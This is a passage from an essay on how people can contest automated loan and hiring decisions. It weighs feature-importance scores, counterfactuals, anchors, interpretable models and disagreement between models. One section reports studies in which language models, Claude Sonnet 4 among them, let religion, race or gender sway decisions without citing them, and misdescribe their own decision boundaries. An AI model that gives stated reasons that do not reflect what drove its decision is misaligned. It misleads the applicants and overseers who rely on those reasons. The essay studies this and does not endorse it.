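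For four refused applicants, the loan amount had the largest importance score. Two of the four had the same most important features, but mostly different changes would have reversed their refusals. The researchers searched for every minimal set of features that would have reversed each refusal if the applicant's values for them had been average. They found six sets for one applicant and fifteen for the other, and the only set on both lists was the loan amount by itself.

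They then recalculated the second applicant's scores with only her loan amount and income free to vary. Each scored 0.5, and changing either would have got her the loan. When they made the cutoff 2.5 percentage points stricter, she would have had to change both, but each still scored 0.5. The model was simple, so the complexity of machine learning does not explain why the scores failed to reflect this difference.

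Their other two case studies involved targeting, not refusals. In one, a simulated firm used Facebook "likes" to advertise to people over 50, and its system picked out a 34-year-old. Removing any one of at least five of this user's likes would have stopped the advertisement. One of these, for the page Brain Pickings, ranked in the top three in only one of five runs of SHAP. In the other study, a charity multiplied one model's prediction of the chance that a household would donate by another model's prediction of the likely amount. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative score in the model of the amount, yet it belonged to all six minimal sets of features that explained why the charity would write to that household.

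Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP's designers meant it to explain predictions, so these results are not evidence of a fault in the method. They favour counterfactual explanations and judge scores by whether a person can see from them what would have changed the decision. That standard is fair to apply to Aisha, because correcting her file achieves nothing unless it changes the result. But counterfactual explanations also need a baseline. One Lending Club applicant asked for $28,000 when the average was $11,878, and the size of the loan was enough to explain the refusal. When the researchers instead compared this applicant with similar people whom the system had approved, the request was only $123 above what they expected, and the only explanation left was that the applicant's income was $32,568 too low.

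### The facts, the reasons and the rejected alternatives

A breakdown scores the values in the bank's file, whether or not they are correct. The −0.14 is the correct score for a ratio of 50 percent, even though Aisha's real ratio is 30 percent. Unless the bank prints the recorded value next to the score, she has no way to spot the mistake. An error can also make a feature look irrelevant. Suppose the bank compares her with a single typical applicant earning £35,000, and its file wrongly lists her income as £35,000 when she earns £60,000. Income then scores zero, so she has no reason to check the entry whose correction would help her most. Facts missing from the file, like her signed contract for a better-paid job, have no score at all.

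She also cannot learn from the scores why the bank considers a feature relevant. If her postcode scored −0.04, that number would be the same whether people in her area really default more often, the training data happened to include a few bad years there, or earlier lenders had avoided the area because of who lived in it. She would need a different objection in each case. Kolářová and Schmude give the example of a planned system that would have rated jobseekers' employability to help counsellors at Austria's employment agency choose support for them. A jobseeker who knew which facts had lowered her rating would still not know whether the agency meant a low rating to bring her more support or less.

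The scores also omit the alternatives that the developers rejected. The bank may have tested a model without postcodes, found it just as accurate, and dropped it because the other one was ready sooner. Aisha would have a strong complaint if she knew this, but her scores describe only the model that the bank kept. The record of rejected alternatives that Selbst and Barocas ask for would include this information. Such a record can also sometimes justify a rule that is too strange to judge by looking at it, by showing that the developers took care.

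Finally, somebody chose what the model should predict. SHAP and LIME start from the model's output, so their scores don't show whether that output was worth predicting. If the bank's managers had told developers to predict profit instead of repayment, Aisha would have received much the same list, and she would not know whom to hold responsible. The scores also leave out most of what Pamuk wants officials to defend, including the metric, the training and the effects on society.

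### What a short list assumes

An applicant may not receive a full set of scores, since a bank with hundreds of features would probably send only the largest few. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that highlight some features and withhold others, namely counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give people they refuse. A list of the largest few scores has much in common with both.

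They find four assumptions behind the belief that such lists are useful. The first is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who is told to raise her income might take a better-paid job and be refused again because she has only just started it, though nobody told her that length of employment counted. The second is that the lender's data provide a common scale for different features. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders' explanations could highlight different features for the same person. SHAP mostly avoids this problem because it measures every feature by its effect on the output, but LIME needs such a scale to determine which people count as similar. The third is that the features matter only to this decision, although someone who stays in a job to improve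 her credit may be giving up better health insurance elsewhere.

These three assumptions mainly affect recourse. The fourth, that the model is stable over time, is monotonic and has only two possible outcomes, matters more for contesting a decision. Suppose a model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job and marks down those who have stayed five years or more. A refused applicant who sees "length of employment" on her list doesn't know whether she has been there too briefly or too long. American guidance allows this vagueness, since a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A feature-importance score is vague in the same way, because its minus sign shows that the feature lowered her estimate but not whether her value was too high or too low. She could challenge a rule that penalises people for staying in a job too long, but she wouldn't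 learn from the list or the score that the bank had applied one.

Someone also has to choose which features to list, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives the decision-maker a new kind of power, which it could use in its own interest. Even a well-meaning lender would have to invade an applicant's privacy, learning about her health, family and plans, to know which features would be most useful to her. The lender could avoid choosing by telling her more, but applicants who are told enough can piece together the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret.

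### When a score clashes with common sense

An applicant may not need any of this missing information, because she can recognise a bad rule from part of it. Suppose LIME gives the size of the loan a positive coefficient, so that asking for more money appears to improve her chances. She knows that this makes no sense, so the model seems to contain an error.

Freiesleben and colleagues credit Selbst and Barocas with the most detailed account of this reasoning, though Selbst and Barocas do not fully endorse it. They say people use intuition, usually without admitting it, to judge whether what a model does is acceptable. They think this works for rules that are obviously good or obviously bad, but not for rules that are merely strange. Intuitions can also be wrong. Very high incomes may go with irregular self-employment, which can make repayment less likely, even though most people would expect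 a higher income always to help.

Freiesleben and his co-authors assume, for the sake of argument, that the applicant's intuition is right, and ask what the clash then proves. Their answer uses four levels of contestability:

| Level | What is wrong | Example with a cutoff of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what the applicant would actually do | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid |
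| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true features warrant | The bank refuses someone whose real chance of repaying is 0.85 |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank would decide wrongly about her or someone very similar | The model gives a near-identical applicant 0.82 when the real chance is 0.77, so the bank wrongly approves him |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for her or someone very similar | The model gives a near-identical applicant 0.70 instead of 0.76, and the bank should refuse him either way |

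Under the bank's own principles, normative and epistemic contestability are both reasons to reverse a decision. An error about a similar person is not, because the decision about the applicant may still be right. If the recorded facts are correct, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy, but the reverse implications do not hold.

Their theorem about LIME reaches only the bottom level, and only under certain conditions. Let k be the feature in question, wₖ its LIME coefficient, p̂ the bank's model, p the real probability of repayment, and g LIME's linear imitation of the model. Let π be an applicant whom the program invents at random, with the value πₖ for feature k. The theorem requires that:

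1. The intuition is correct, so that, other things being equal, a higher value of k never lowers p.
2. LIME has the opposite sign, so that wₖ < 0.
3. Every invented applicant lies within a fixed distance ε of the real one.
4. The program varies the features independently of one another.
5. The imitation is close enough to the model: E[(g(π) − p̂(π))²] < Var(wₖπₖ).

It follows that p̂(x) ≠ p(x) for at least one x within ε. (The same holds with the signs reversed for a feature that should never help.)

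If the model were right about everyone within ε, its estimates would never fall as k rises, because the real probability never does, but LIME's line does fall. The never-falling curve closest to a falling line is a flat line at its average height, and the mean squared gap between the two is the variance of wₖπₖ. The imitation's error would therefore be at least that large, which contradicts the fifth condition.

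That condition can be strict. Suppose the program spreads the invented incomes evenly over £3,000 either side of the applicant's own, and LIME's coefficient is −0.01 for each £1,000. The variance is 0.01² × 3 = 0.0003, so the root-mean-square difference between the imitation and the model has to stay within about 1.7 percentage points. If the coefficient were half as large, the limit would be 0.9 points. An applicant therefore needs to know how closely the imitation fits the model and what range of incomes was sampled, as well as the coefficient. The third condition also excludes LIME in its usual form, because it gives even distant applicants a very small weight.

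### How little the clash proves

A counterexample shows that the theorem cannot establish anything stronger. The only feature, x, runs from 0 to 1, and an applicant's real chance of repaying equals x. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, and the bank lends when the estimate is above 0.5. With ε = 0.1, LIME finds a slope of −2 for an applicant with x = 0.6 and fits the model perfectly, although a higher x really makes repayment more likely. The model's estimates for similar applicants are also badly wrong, such as 0.9 instead of 0.55 at x = 0.55, but it correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

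This applicant got her loan, so she has nothing to contest. We can fix the example by raising the cutoff to 0.90 and choosing an applicant with x = 0.65. The model gives her 0.70 when the true value is 0.65, and the slope is still −2. The bank correctly refuses her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

With the original cutoff of 0.5, however, every refused applicant who finds this clash has been seriously misjudged, because these applicants have an x of 0.75 or more and are the best risks of all. So the same clash can accompany a correct refusal or a seriously mistaken one, and nobody can tell which from the LIME coefficient.

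Freiesleben and colleagues also produced a clash with real data, using 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree with no limit on its size and looked for the refused applicant whose result was easiest to reverse, who had asked for a loan of 1,344. LIME gave the loan amount a positive coefficient of 0.06, and the tree would indeed have approved a loan larger by 38. Either the refusal or the approval looks wrong, but if the mistake is the approval, the applicant has no claim to a loan.

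The tree classified 68 percent of the people in its test set correctly. Since 70 percent of the borrowers in the data were good risks, a bank could have been right slightly more often by approving everyone. The clash pointed to a model that no bank should use. That is a good ground for contesting the rule, though it does not show that this applicant would repay. Freiesleben and his co-authors set out to study reversals of single decisions, so such evidence counts for little in their levels.

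Aisha's case shows another limit of these scores. Even if the bank's model were perfect, with p̂ equal to p for everybody, its decision could be wrong because the bank applied the model to a ratio of 50 percent when hers is 30. The model's estimates would never conflict with a sound intuition, and she would find nothing odd in her LIME coefficients however long she studied them.

### What the scores are still good for

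Requiring an explanation to prove that a decision was wrong is demanding. Huang and Grote's triggering standard requires only a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that errors about similar people can be a starting point for a challenge, but they call it a weak one because most models are wrong about somebody. Some evidence of error is stronger, however. A slightly odd coefficient means little, but if a bank refuses an applicant a smaller loan and would approve a larger one, it should investigate, since its staff can find out which decision is wrong much more easily than the applicant can.

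Kolářová and Schmude argue for a low threshold of this kind. If an organisation says that its algorithm is race-neutral and a decision appears racially biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review through a simple channel. The institution would then have to establish whether the decision was legitimate. Their position paper includes no data on how often such reviews would find a real error. With enough features, almost any refused applicant could find a score that looks odd to her, so the bank would need a way to decide which complaints to examine first.

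Scores are more conclusive when the complaint is that the bank used a feature it should not have. Under an interventional calculation, where unused features always score zero, an exact score of −0.04 for Aisha's postcode would prove that the model used it. A score of zero would not prove that the model ignored it, because the postcode's effects may have cancelled out or the baseline may have had the same postcode. A nonzero score also does not show whether the postcode stands in for race.

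Scores may even have an advantage over counterfactuals here. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation based on the easiest change might never mention race, because nobody can change it, and might leave a person believing that she could have changed the outcome. A list of the factors that counted most against her would include race, and she may need to know that to contest the decision.

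Scores can also help someone find an error in their record. The −0.14 would lead Aisha to check her debt-to-income ratio first, and if the bank printed "50 percent" beside it, she would see the mistake at once. But the printed value is what reveals the error, so she could also find it if the bank sent her the contents of her file without scores. The scores would save her time if the file had three hundred entries and the error was in one with a large score.

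### Could a list of weights stand in for the rule?

Vredenburgh points out in *The Right to Explanation* that software can cheaply identify a decision's criteria and their weights. If such a list amounted to a rule-based explanation, banks could provide one for almost nothing.

For some systems, a list of weights does give the rule. Suppose a lender gives 30 points for a debt ratio below 40 percent, 20 for a permanent job and 10 for five years at the same address, and lends to anyone with at least 40 points. The criteria, weights and pass mark are the whole rule, and any applicant can use them to check her own total. These weights are the same for everyone, whereas Aisha's −0.14 describes one person compared with one baseline. If the model combines features in complicated ways, another applicant with a debt ratio of 50 percent might get −0.05. Software can easily produce Aisha's list of scores,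 but that list doesn't include the rule used to decide her application.

Vredenburgh also wants people to have the main reasons for a rule, and no program can work these out from a model's outputs. Somebody at the bank has to write down why it treats debt as a reason to refuse applicants and why it kept postcodes in the model. This might be affordable, because the bank would do it once for each model, not for each applicant. The expense would depend largely on whether the developers kept notes.

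Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge that an institution can word a written justification to satisfy readers without telling them the truth about the system. They conclude that people also need descriptive explanations, so that they have evidence to check the justification against. If Aisha's bank announced that it did not use postcodes, an exact score of −0.04 for her postcode would show that the announcement was false.

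## Do counterfactuals, extracted rules or written rationales do better?

Aisha could not work out from her feature-importance scores what would have changed the bank's decision. With a counterfactual explanation, the bank would tell her directly, for example that it would have lent to her if her debt-to-income ratio had been below 35 percent. She would not need to know the model's approval cutoff or how the model combines her features.

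### Searching for the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues turn the usual training procedure around. In training, a program keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs fit. In their search, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

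Here f is the model, x is the list of the applicant's recorded features, and y′ is the output she would need, such as 0.81 at a bank with a cutoff of 0.80. The distance between the real and the altered applicant is d(x, x′), and λ is the weight the search gives to reaching y′. The program raises λ in steps until the altered applicant's score is close enough to y′.

For the distance, they suggest

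d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, summed over all features k

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Suppose it is 3 years for time in a job and 10 percentage points for the debt ratio. Six more years in the job would be a distance of 6/3 = 2, and a debt ratio 15 points lower would be a distance of 15/10 = 1.5. If either change were enough for approval, the applicant would be told about the debt ratio because that change is smaller by this measure. This distance also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easy to read.

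The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. With ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual raised the grade average to an implausible 5.3. With the distance above, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the test score to 33.5. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions, because a counterfactual reveals only some of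 the facts a decision depends on.

They expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions mainly by narrowing the search for errors. An institution may hold tens of thousands of entries about a person, too many for her to check. If she learns that a low income led to her refusal, she knows to check the income the institution recorded. The institution can tell her this without disclosing how its model works.

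### Three kinds of mistake

Huang and Grote examine how far this works for different errors. It works best for discrimination. A job applicant who learns that she would have got an interview if she had been white may need no other evidence to demand a review, even if the employer's model treats racial groups equally on average. Kyle Behm would have needed more than the counterfactual that a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and had little to do with the work. Someone whose illness had affected her earlier jobs could receive the same counterfactual and be unable to use it.

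A counterfactual about race also requires the model to take race as an input. If a bank does not record race, nobody can change it in the file and rerun the model, but the bank could still be using postcodes as a proxy for race.

Their next example is Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have rated his risk as high if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense in general, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this inherited blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95 percent of people, he can now argue that he belongs to the other 5 percent.

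To make this argument, he had to know which pattern the model had applied to him. But he also had to know about iron, anaemia and his own disorder, and the hospital had to pick the one counterfactual that mentioned his diet. The argument might still fail, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may be correct for a reason the model did not use.

In the remaining case, the bank has Aisha's debt ratio wrong. If it tells her it would have approved a ratio below 35 percent, she can see at once that something is wrong, because her actual ratio is 30 percent. She also learns that the error changed the result, which she could not learn from her scores. With her payslips, that would probably be enough to overturn the refusal.

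But she may never receive that counterfactual. If two more years in her job would also have got her the mortgage, and the program counts that as the smaller change, the bank will tell her about her job instead of the 50 percent. Clerical errors can turn up in any field, so no method of choosing counterfactuals will reliably find them. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should simply show her the data it holds, correct any mistakes and run the application again.

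### Many true answers

In all three cases, the difficulty is that a refusal usually has many true counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had had one more year of experience, and would also have hired if he had been white. A program that looks for the smallest change might report only the missing year of experience. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, however large a change it is scored as, because race is not a permissible ground for the decision and there is no neutral way to measure which change is smallest.

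The counterfactuals that help people contest decisions are mostly different from those that help with recourse, because recourse methods deliberately leave out traits that nobody can change, such as race and age. These are often the traits that should not have counted in the decision.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, point out that when many applicants follow the same advice, the data change, and the advice may no longer work once the institution retrains its model. This doesn't affect a person contesting a decision, because she is asking about the model that refused her. But the institution must have kept a copy of that model or calculated her counterfactuals at the time, as Wachter and colleagues recommend.

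Testing each forbidden trait separately is not enough either. A model might refuse a non-white woman, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, but approve her if both were. She would have a strong complaint that neither separate test would reveal. With n traits that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, which is 3 for two traits, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

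A decision-maker can exploit this abundance by choosing which explanation to give. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that the trend towards recourse explanations makes such manipulation possible. Kenji's employer could tell him about the extra year of experience without mentioning race. The explanation would be true, but Kenji might spend a year gaining experience he should never have needed.

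Banks have a similar freedom when they choose a baseline for feature-importance scores, but a counterfactual is easier to check. Anyone with access to the model can enter the altered facts and see whether the decision changes. This check can expose a counterfactual that an institution invented, but it reveals one that was left out only if somebody thinks to test it.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy is to give people explanations that help them understand the decision. Huang and Grote reply that such explanations are still too limited for contesting the decision. Kenji has grounds to object if being of a different race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason for his rejection.

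### Letting the affected person choose the questions

Huang and Grote propose that affected people choose the counterfactuals themselves. Each person could query the model a limited number of times. Behm could have checked whether a different test score would have changed the decision, and then whether a different race would have, instead of learning that he would have got the job with a doctorate, which might be true but is no use to him.

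People do not always know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about his life than his doctor does but not which details matter. They propose providing case workers who know the model, the field and earlier disputes. A case worker who learned of Behm's diagnosis could suggest testing the personality score. People could also receive a short public document about the model, with an added list of the features that matter most on average. Someone allowed only a few questions could start with the most plausible errors or spread the questions across different kinds of facts.

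This would be much more expensive than an automatic message, because case workers need salaries and training. It also creates a privacy risk, since a person who asks enough questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. The known protections work only if the number of questions is limited, but people who can ask fewer questions are less likely to find an error. People could also use what they learn to manipulate their applications, and those who are already well off are best placed to do so. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this expense and risk is acceptable. They note that the alternatives also have drawbacks, since having independent experts certify models, for instance, gives the affected person no part in challenging a decision.

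Some of the conflict between privacy and usefulness seems avoidable. The checks for protected traits are the same for everyone, so the bank could run all 31 combinations automatically, under a regulator's supervision, and report only whether any changed the decision. The applicant could then save her questions for facts only she knows, such as her correct debt ratio.

### What a near miss proves

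A counterfactual can look like proof of a mistake when the change is tiny. A decision tree rejected the German borrower but would have approved him if his loan had been larger by 38, a difference of little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Most people would say that two such similar applicants should get the same decision.

If this intuition is correct, a refused applicant and her counterfactual ought to receive the same decision when they lie within a small distance ε of each other. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model, which gives them different decisions, must then be wrong about at least one of them. But the error may be in the decision about the counterfactual. In their earlier counterexample, an applicant's real chance of repaying is x, the model's estimate is 2x for any x below 0.5, and the bank lends when the estimate is above 0.5. It refuses an applicant with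 x = 0.20, whose estimate is 0.40, and would approve her at x = 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. Her real chance of repaying is below 0.5 in both cases, so neither version should get a loan, and the model's error is the approval at x = 0.26.

The intuition is also doubtful near a cutoff. If a bank lends to people with more than an 80 percent chance of repaying, it should by its own standard approve someone with an 80.1 percent chance and refuse someone with a 79.9 percent chance. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of applicants aged 17 and 18, of whom only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. An applicant who just misses the cutoff can therefore nearly always find a close counterfactual, but it doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

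### Conditions that fix the result

Some methods extract rules from a model. One such rule is an anchor, a short list of conditions under which people similar to the affected person almost always get the same decision. To test an anchor, a program generates similar applicants and measures what share of those who meet the conditions get that decision. This share is the anchor's precision. Aisha's anchor might be "a debt ratio above 45 percent and less than five years in the job". A precision of 0.95 would mean that the model refuses 95 percent of the generated applicants who meet both conditions.

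This is closer to a rule than a list of scores is, and Aisha would immediately see that the first condition does not describe her. But an anchor contains only conditions that are enough for a refusal. She could not tell from it whether the bank would approve her if she did not meet them, because it might refuse her on some other ground.

Suppose an applicant believes that anyone with enough savings to cover two years of payments should get a loan, but her anchor shows that the model refuses people regardless of savings. Freiesleben and colleagues prove another theorem about this kind of conflict. Suppose her belief is correct and the anchor's precision is 1 − δ. If more than a share δ of similar applicants meet both her condition and the anchor's, the model wrongly refuses at least one of them. For example, with a precision of 0.95, the model approves at most 5 percent of the similar applicants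 who meet the anchor's conditions. If 10 percent of all similar applicants meet those conditions and have the savings, the model must refuse some people who should get a loan.

Again, these people need not include the applicant. If she has the savings, and savings are enough to justify a loan, then the bank was wrong to refuse her. But she could have concluded that from the refusal alone, without the anchor. She needs evidence that savings are enough, and an anchor cannot supply it.

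### Knowing the whole rule

An anchor covers only people like the applicant. A bank could instead train a simple surrogate model to imitate the complex one for all applicants, much as Vredenburgh suggests. Wachter and colleagues point out that simplified models trade off accuracy, ease of understanding and the range of cases covered. A simplified model that is right about small changes to Aisha's finances may be wrong about large ones, as can happen with LIME, depending on its width setting.

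A surrogate that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that institutions making high-stakes decisions should therefore stop explaining black boxes and instead use models that people can understand. An applicant who could see the full rule could work out every counterfactual herself, so the bank could not hide the inconvenient ones and she would not have to limit her questions. But the bank would have to give up its trade secret, and applicants could game the rule more easily.

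An understandable model is not necessarily less accurate. On the 1,000 German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a decision tree limited to three questions per applicant. It classified 73 percent of the people in the test set correctly, compared with 68 percent for the tree with no size limit. It rejected about 7 percent of the good borrowers, compared with about 26 percent for the larger tree. However, the small tree did only slightly better than approving everyone.

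The small tree refuses anyone whose current account falls into certain categories and who wants a loan for more than 31.5 months. This rule covers 83 people in the training data. One good borrower whom it refused could learn exactly which rule the bank had applied, but not why the limit was 31.5 months, beyond the fact that it was a useful place for the algorithm to divide past borrowers.

So even knowing a rule completely doesn't tell the borrower why it is justified, but it does make it much easier to ask for a justification. He could ask how many of those 83 people had repaid their loans. If most had defaulted, the bank would have a reasonable defence, and if half had repaid, he could argue that the rule was too crude. He could also ask whether the bank had considered savings, and whether a slightly more detailed rule would have spared people like him.

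### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model can read an entire application, recommend a decision and write a paragraph of reasons for it. That paragraph can name a standard and apply it to the facts, so it seems to be the kind of explanation Vredenburgh asks for. It might reveal Aisha's problem by mentioning that her debts were 50 percent of her income. But she can use it to challenge the reasoning behind the decision only if the stated reasons produced the decision.

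*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven language models that made decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. Another language model read a sample of the applications and suggested facts that might influence the decisions. For each fact, the researchers created two versions of each application, one with the fact added or emphasised and one without it, and compared the decisions. They counted a fact as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

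Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In the hiring test, several models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans by about three to five percentage points, usually without mentioning gender or race.

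These effects are small, and for about a third of the influences the researchers detected, the 95 percent confidence interval included zero. The models also often disclosed more than the loan example suggests. Among the combinations of model and fact that did not qualify as hidden influences, 83 percent were excluded because the model had cited the fact. All seven models are now at least a year old. Still, the loan example shows a serious problem with relying on such reasons. Both paragraphs were sensible, and either applicant would have found it hard to object to the reasoning, but when a model can defend the opposite decision equally well, its rationale does not show why it made this one.

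The wording of the reasons can also depend on who the applicant appears to be. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying signs of gender and ethnic background but not work history, education or skills. When the models assessed the whole profile, they estimated salaries 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and simulated evaluator. For a woman with an estimate of £40,000, the gap is roughly £400 to £1,100. The written reasons for the female versions used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about agency, such as decisive or ambitious. A woman described as supportive and kind would have no way of knowing that a man with her record would have been called ambitious.

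She could instead ask the model what would have changed its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models this question after the models had predicted people's incomes, house prices and whether patients had heart disease. The researchers had collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of the features, so they could check whether a suggested change would alter the prediction and whether a smaller one would have been enough.

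When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always named a change that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time. Similarly, telling Aisha that she would have got the mortgage with a vastly higher income wouldn't show her how much more she needed to earn. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to suggest one that was too small. In the income test, the share that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent, so an applicant could make the suggested change and still be refused. On average, the models found the smallest effective change only 15 percent of the time.

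Testing a language model is better than asking it about itself. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave fourteen models matched pairs of résumés and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. It found differences by race and gender without using any written reasons, and the direction of the bias depended on the model. Huang and Grote's case worker could run a similar test for one applicant by changing her name, removing a sentence about her religion or correcting her debt ratio, and then running the application again. This works even if the bank does not record race, because a language model reads the name and everything else in the text.

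Such a test works better for some errors than for others. If a corrected debt ratio turns a refusal into an approval every time, Aisha has strong evidence. But a language model may give different answers to the same application, so the case worker would have to run each version many times to rule out chance. A bias of three or four percentage points across thousands of applicants will leave most individual decisions unchanged, so a person could test her own application thoroughly and find no sign of the bias.

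## What evidence would warrant overturning a decision?

A bank can usually dismiss an odd feature-importance score or a surprising counterfactual, because the error behind it may concern someone other than the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look for evidence that would require a bank, by its own principles, to reverse a refusal. Those principles are to lend to people who will repay and to take no more risk than its cutoff allows. The paper identifies three kinds of such evidence: disagreement among models as good as the bank's, errors in the recorded facts, and relevant facts that the model never considered.

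### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices that the data do not determine. Some are deliberate, such as the type of model, while others follow convention or are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices could have produced an equally good model that would have approved an applicant the bank refused. Researchers call this disagreement between equally good models predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set.

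Let d be the correct decision about an applicant, given her true features and the bank's cutoff. Let d̂ be the decision of a model drawn at random from those that the bank's procedure could have produced. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal,

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. If she should get the loan, 70 are wrong, and if she should not, 30 are wrong. Either way, the estimated chance that such a model is wrong about her is at least 30 percent.

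The models are equally supported only if they come from the same data and selection procedure, meet the same performance standard, and differ only in choices the procedure left open. Freiesleben and colleagues think similar accuracy is not enough, because a model could be as accurate as the bank's while ignoring what its developers know about lending. The bank also has to draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's features. Otherwise it could pick 100 models that agree about her.

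The bound is easy to misread. It gives the chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about the applicant, whereas she wants to know whether the refusal she received was wrong. The two can come apart badly:

| Models that approve her, out of 100 | Estimated lower bound on the chance of error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 95 | 5% |

In the last row, nearly every model would have given her the loan, but the bank happened to use one of the other five. If these models are usually right, she has an excellent case, yet her bound is as low as it is for someone whom 95 models refuse. The bank should therefore tell her how many models would have approved her loan, as well as the bound.

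The result also assumes that the recorded facts are correct. All 100 models would use Aisha's recorded debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent, even if that figure is wrong, and they might all refuse her. The bound also doesn't apply if the bank has good reason to think its chosen model is better than the rest, because that model is then no longer a random draw. Agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right, since models trained on data from the same recession may share the same mistake. A small set of models also tends to understate disagreement. If the true split is even and the bank trains only two models, they will agree half the time, so the estimate will average 25 percent instead of 50.

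Models can reach different decisions about an applicant for two reasons. With a cutoff of 0.80, their estimates might all lie between 0.78 and 0.82, in which case they roughly agree about her chances and she is a marginal case. Or the estimates might run from 0.55 to 0.95, which suggests the bank has little useful data about people like her. In the second case, the bank has more to gain from asking her for further information.

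Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that institutions should tell people how much the models disagreed in their case. A 30 percent chance of error surely meets Huang and Grote's standard for triggering a review. It is a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, since 70 equally good models would also have refused the applicant. A bank that approved everyone in her position would be lending to people whom most of its models rate as too risky.

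### When the recorded facts are wrong

An applicant's file can be wrong in many ways. She may have changed jobs since the bank last checked, her credit history may list the same debt twice, or the file may include a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. She normally sees only the entries she supplied herself.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a result about such errors, assuming that the bank's model decides correctly whenever it is given the true facts about an applicant. If she can prove what those facts are, and the model decides differently when given them, then the original decision was wrong. The assumption is strong, because no real model is right about everyone. But the bank could hardly avoid the conclusion by denying the assumption, because it would be questioning the model it relied on to refuse her.

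The bank has to correct all the errors together. Suppose an applicant scores 0.71, below the cutoff of 0.80, and her file contains a namesake's court judgment and an out-of-date employment status. Removing the judgment raises her score to 0.77, and updating her employment raises it to 0.78, so neither correction alone is enough. Both together might raise it to 0.84. Correcting every error can also count against her. If the file also omits a loan she still owes, and including it lowers the corrected score to 0.79, the refusal stands even though the bank had several facts wrong.

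She therefore needs to see the data the bank used and to query the model a limited number of times. Knowing where each entry came from also helps. Open Provenance, an online demonstration of automatically generated explanations, shows a loan applicant which agency supplied her credit history, which supplied her credit score, and when. With that information she could get the agency to correct its record, so the next lender doesn't receive the same mistake.

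Of the three kinds of evidence, evidence of a factual error in the application data gives the clearest grounds for reversal. A payslip or a court record can establish the true fact, and the bank can rerun the application in seconds without anyone having to agree on whether the model is good.

### When the model never considered a relevant fact

A file can be accurate and still leave out something important. Suppose a bank requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, and 76 percent of people with an applicant's recorded features repay. The bank correctly refuses her on those features. But she also has a signed contract for a better-paid job, and 88 percent of people with the same features and such a contract repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call the contract overruling evidence because taking it into account changes the correct decision. They compare it to the drafts and version history that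 a student accused of cheating might use to show that she wrote an essay herself.

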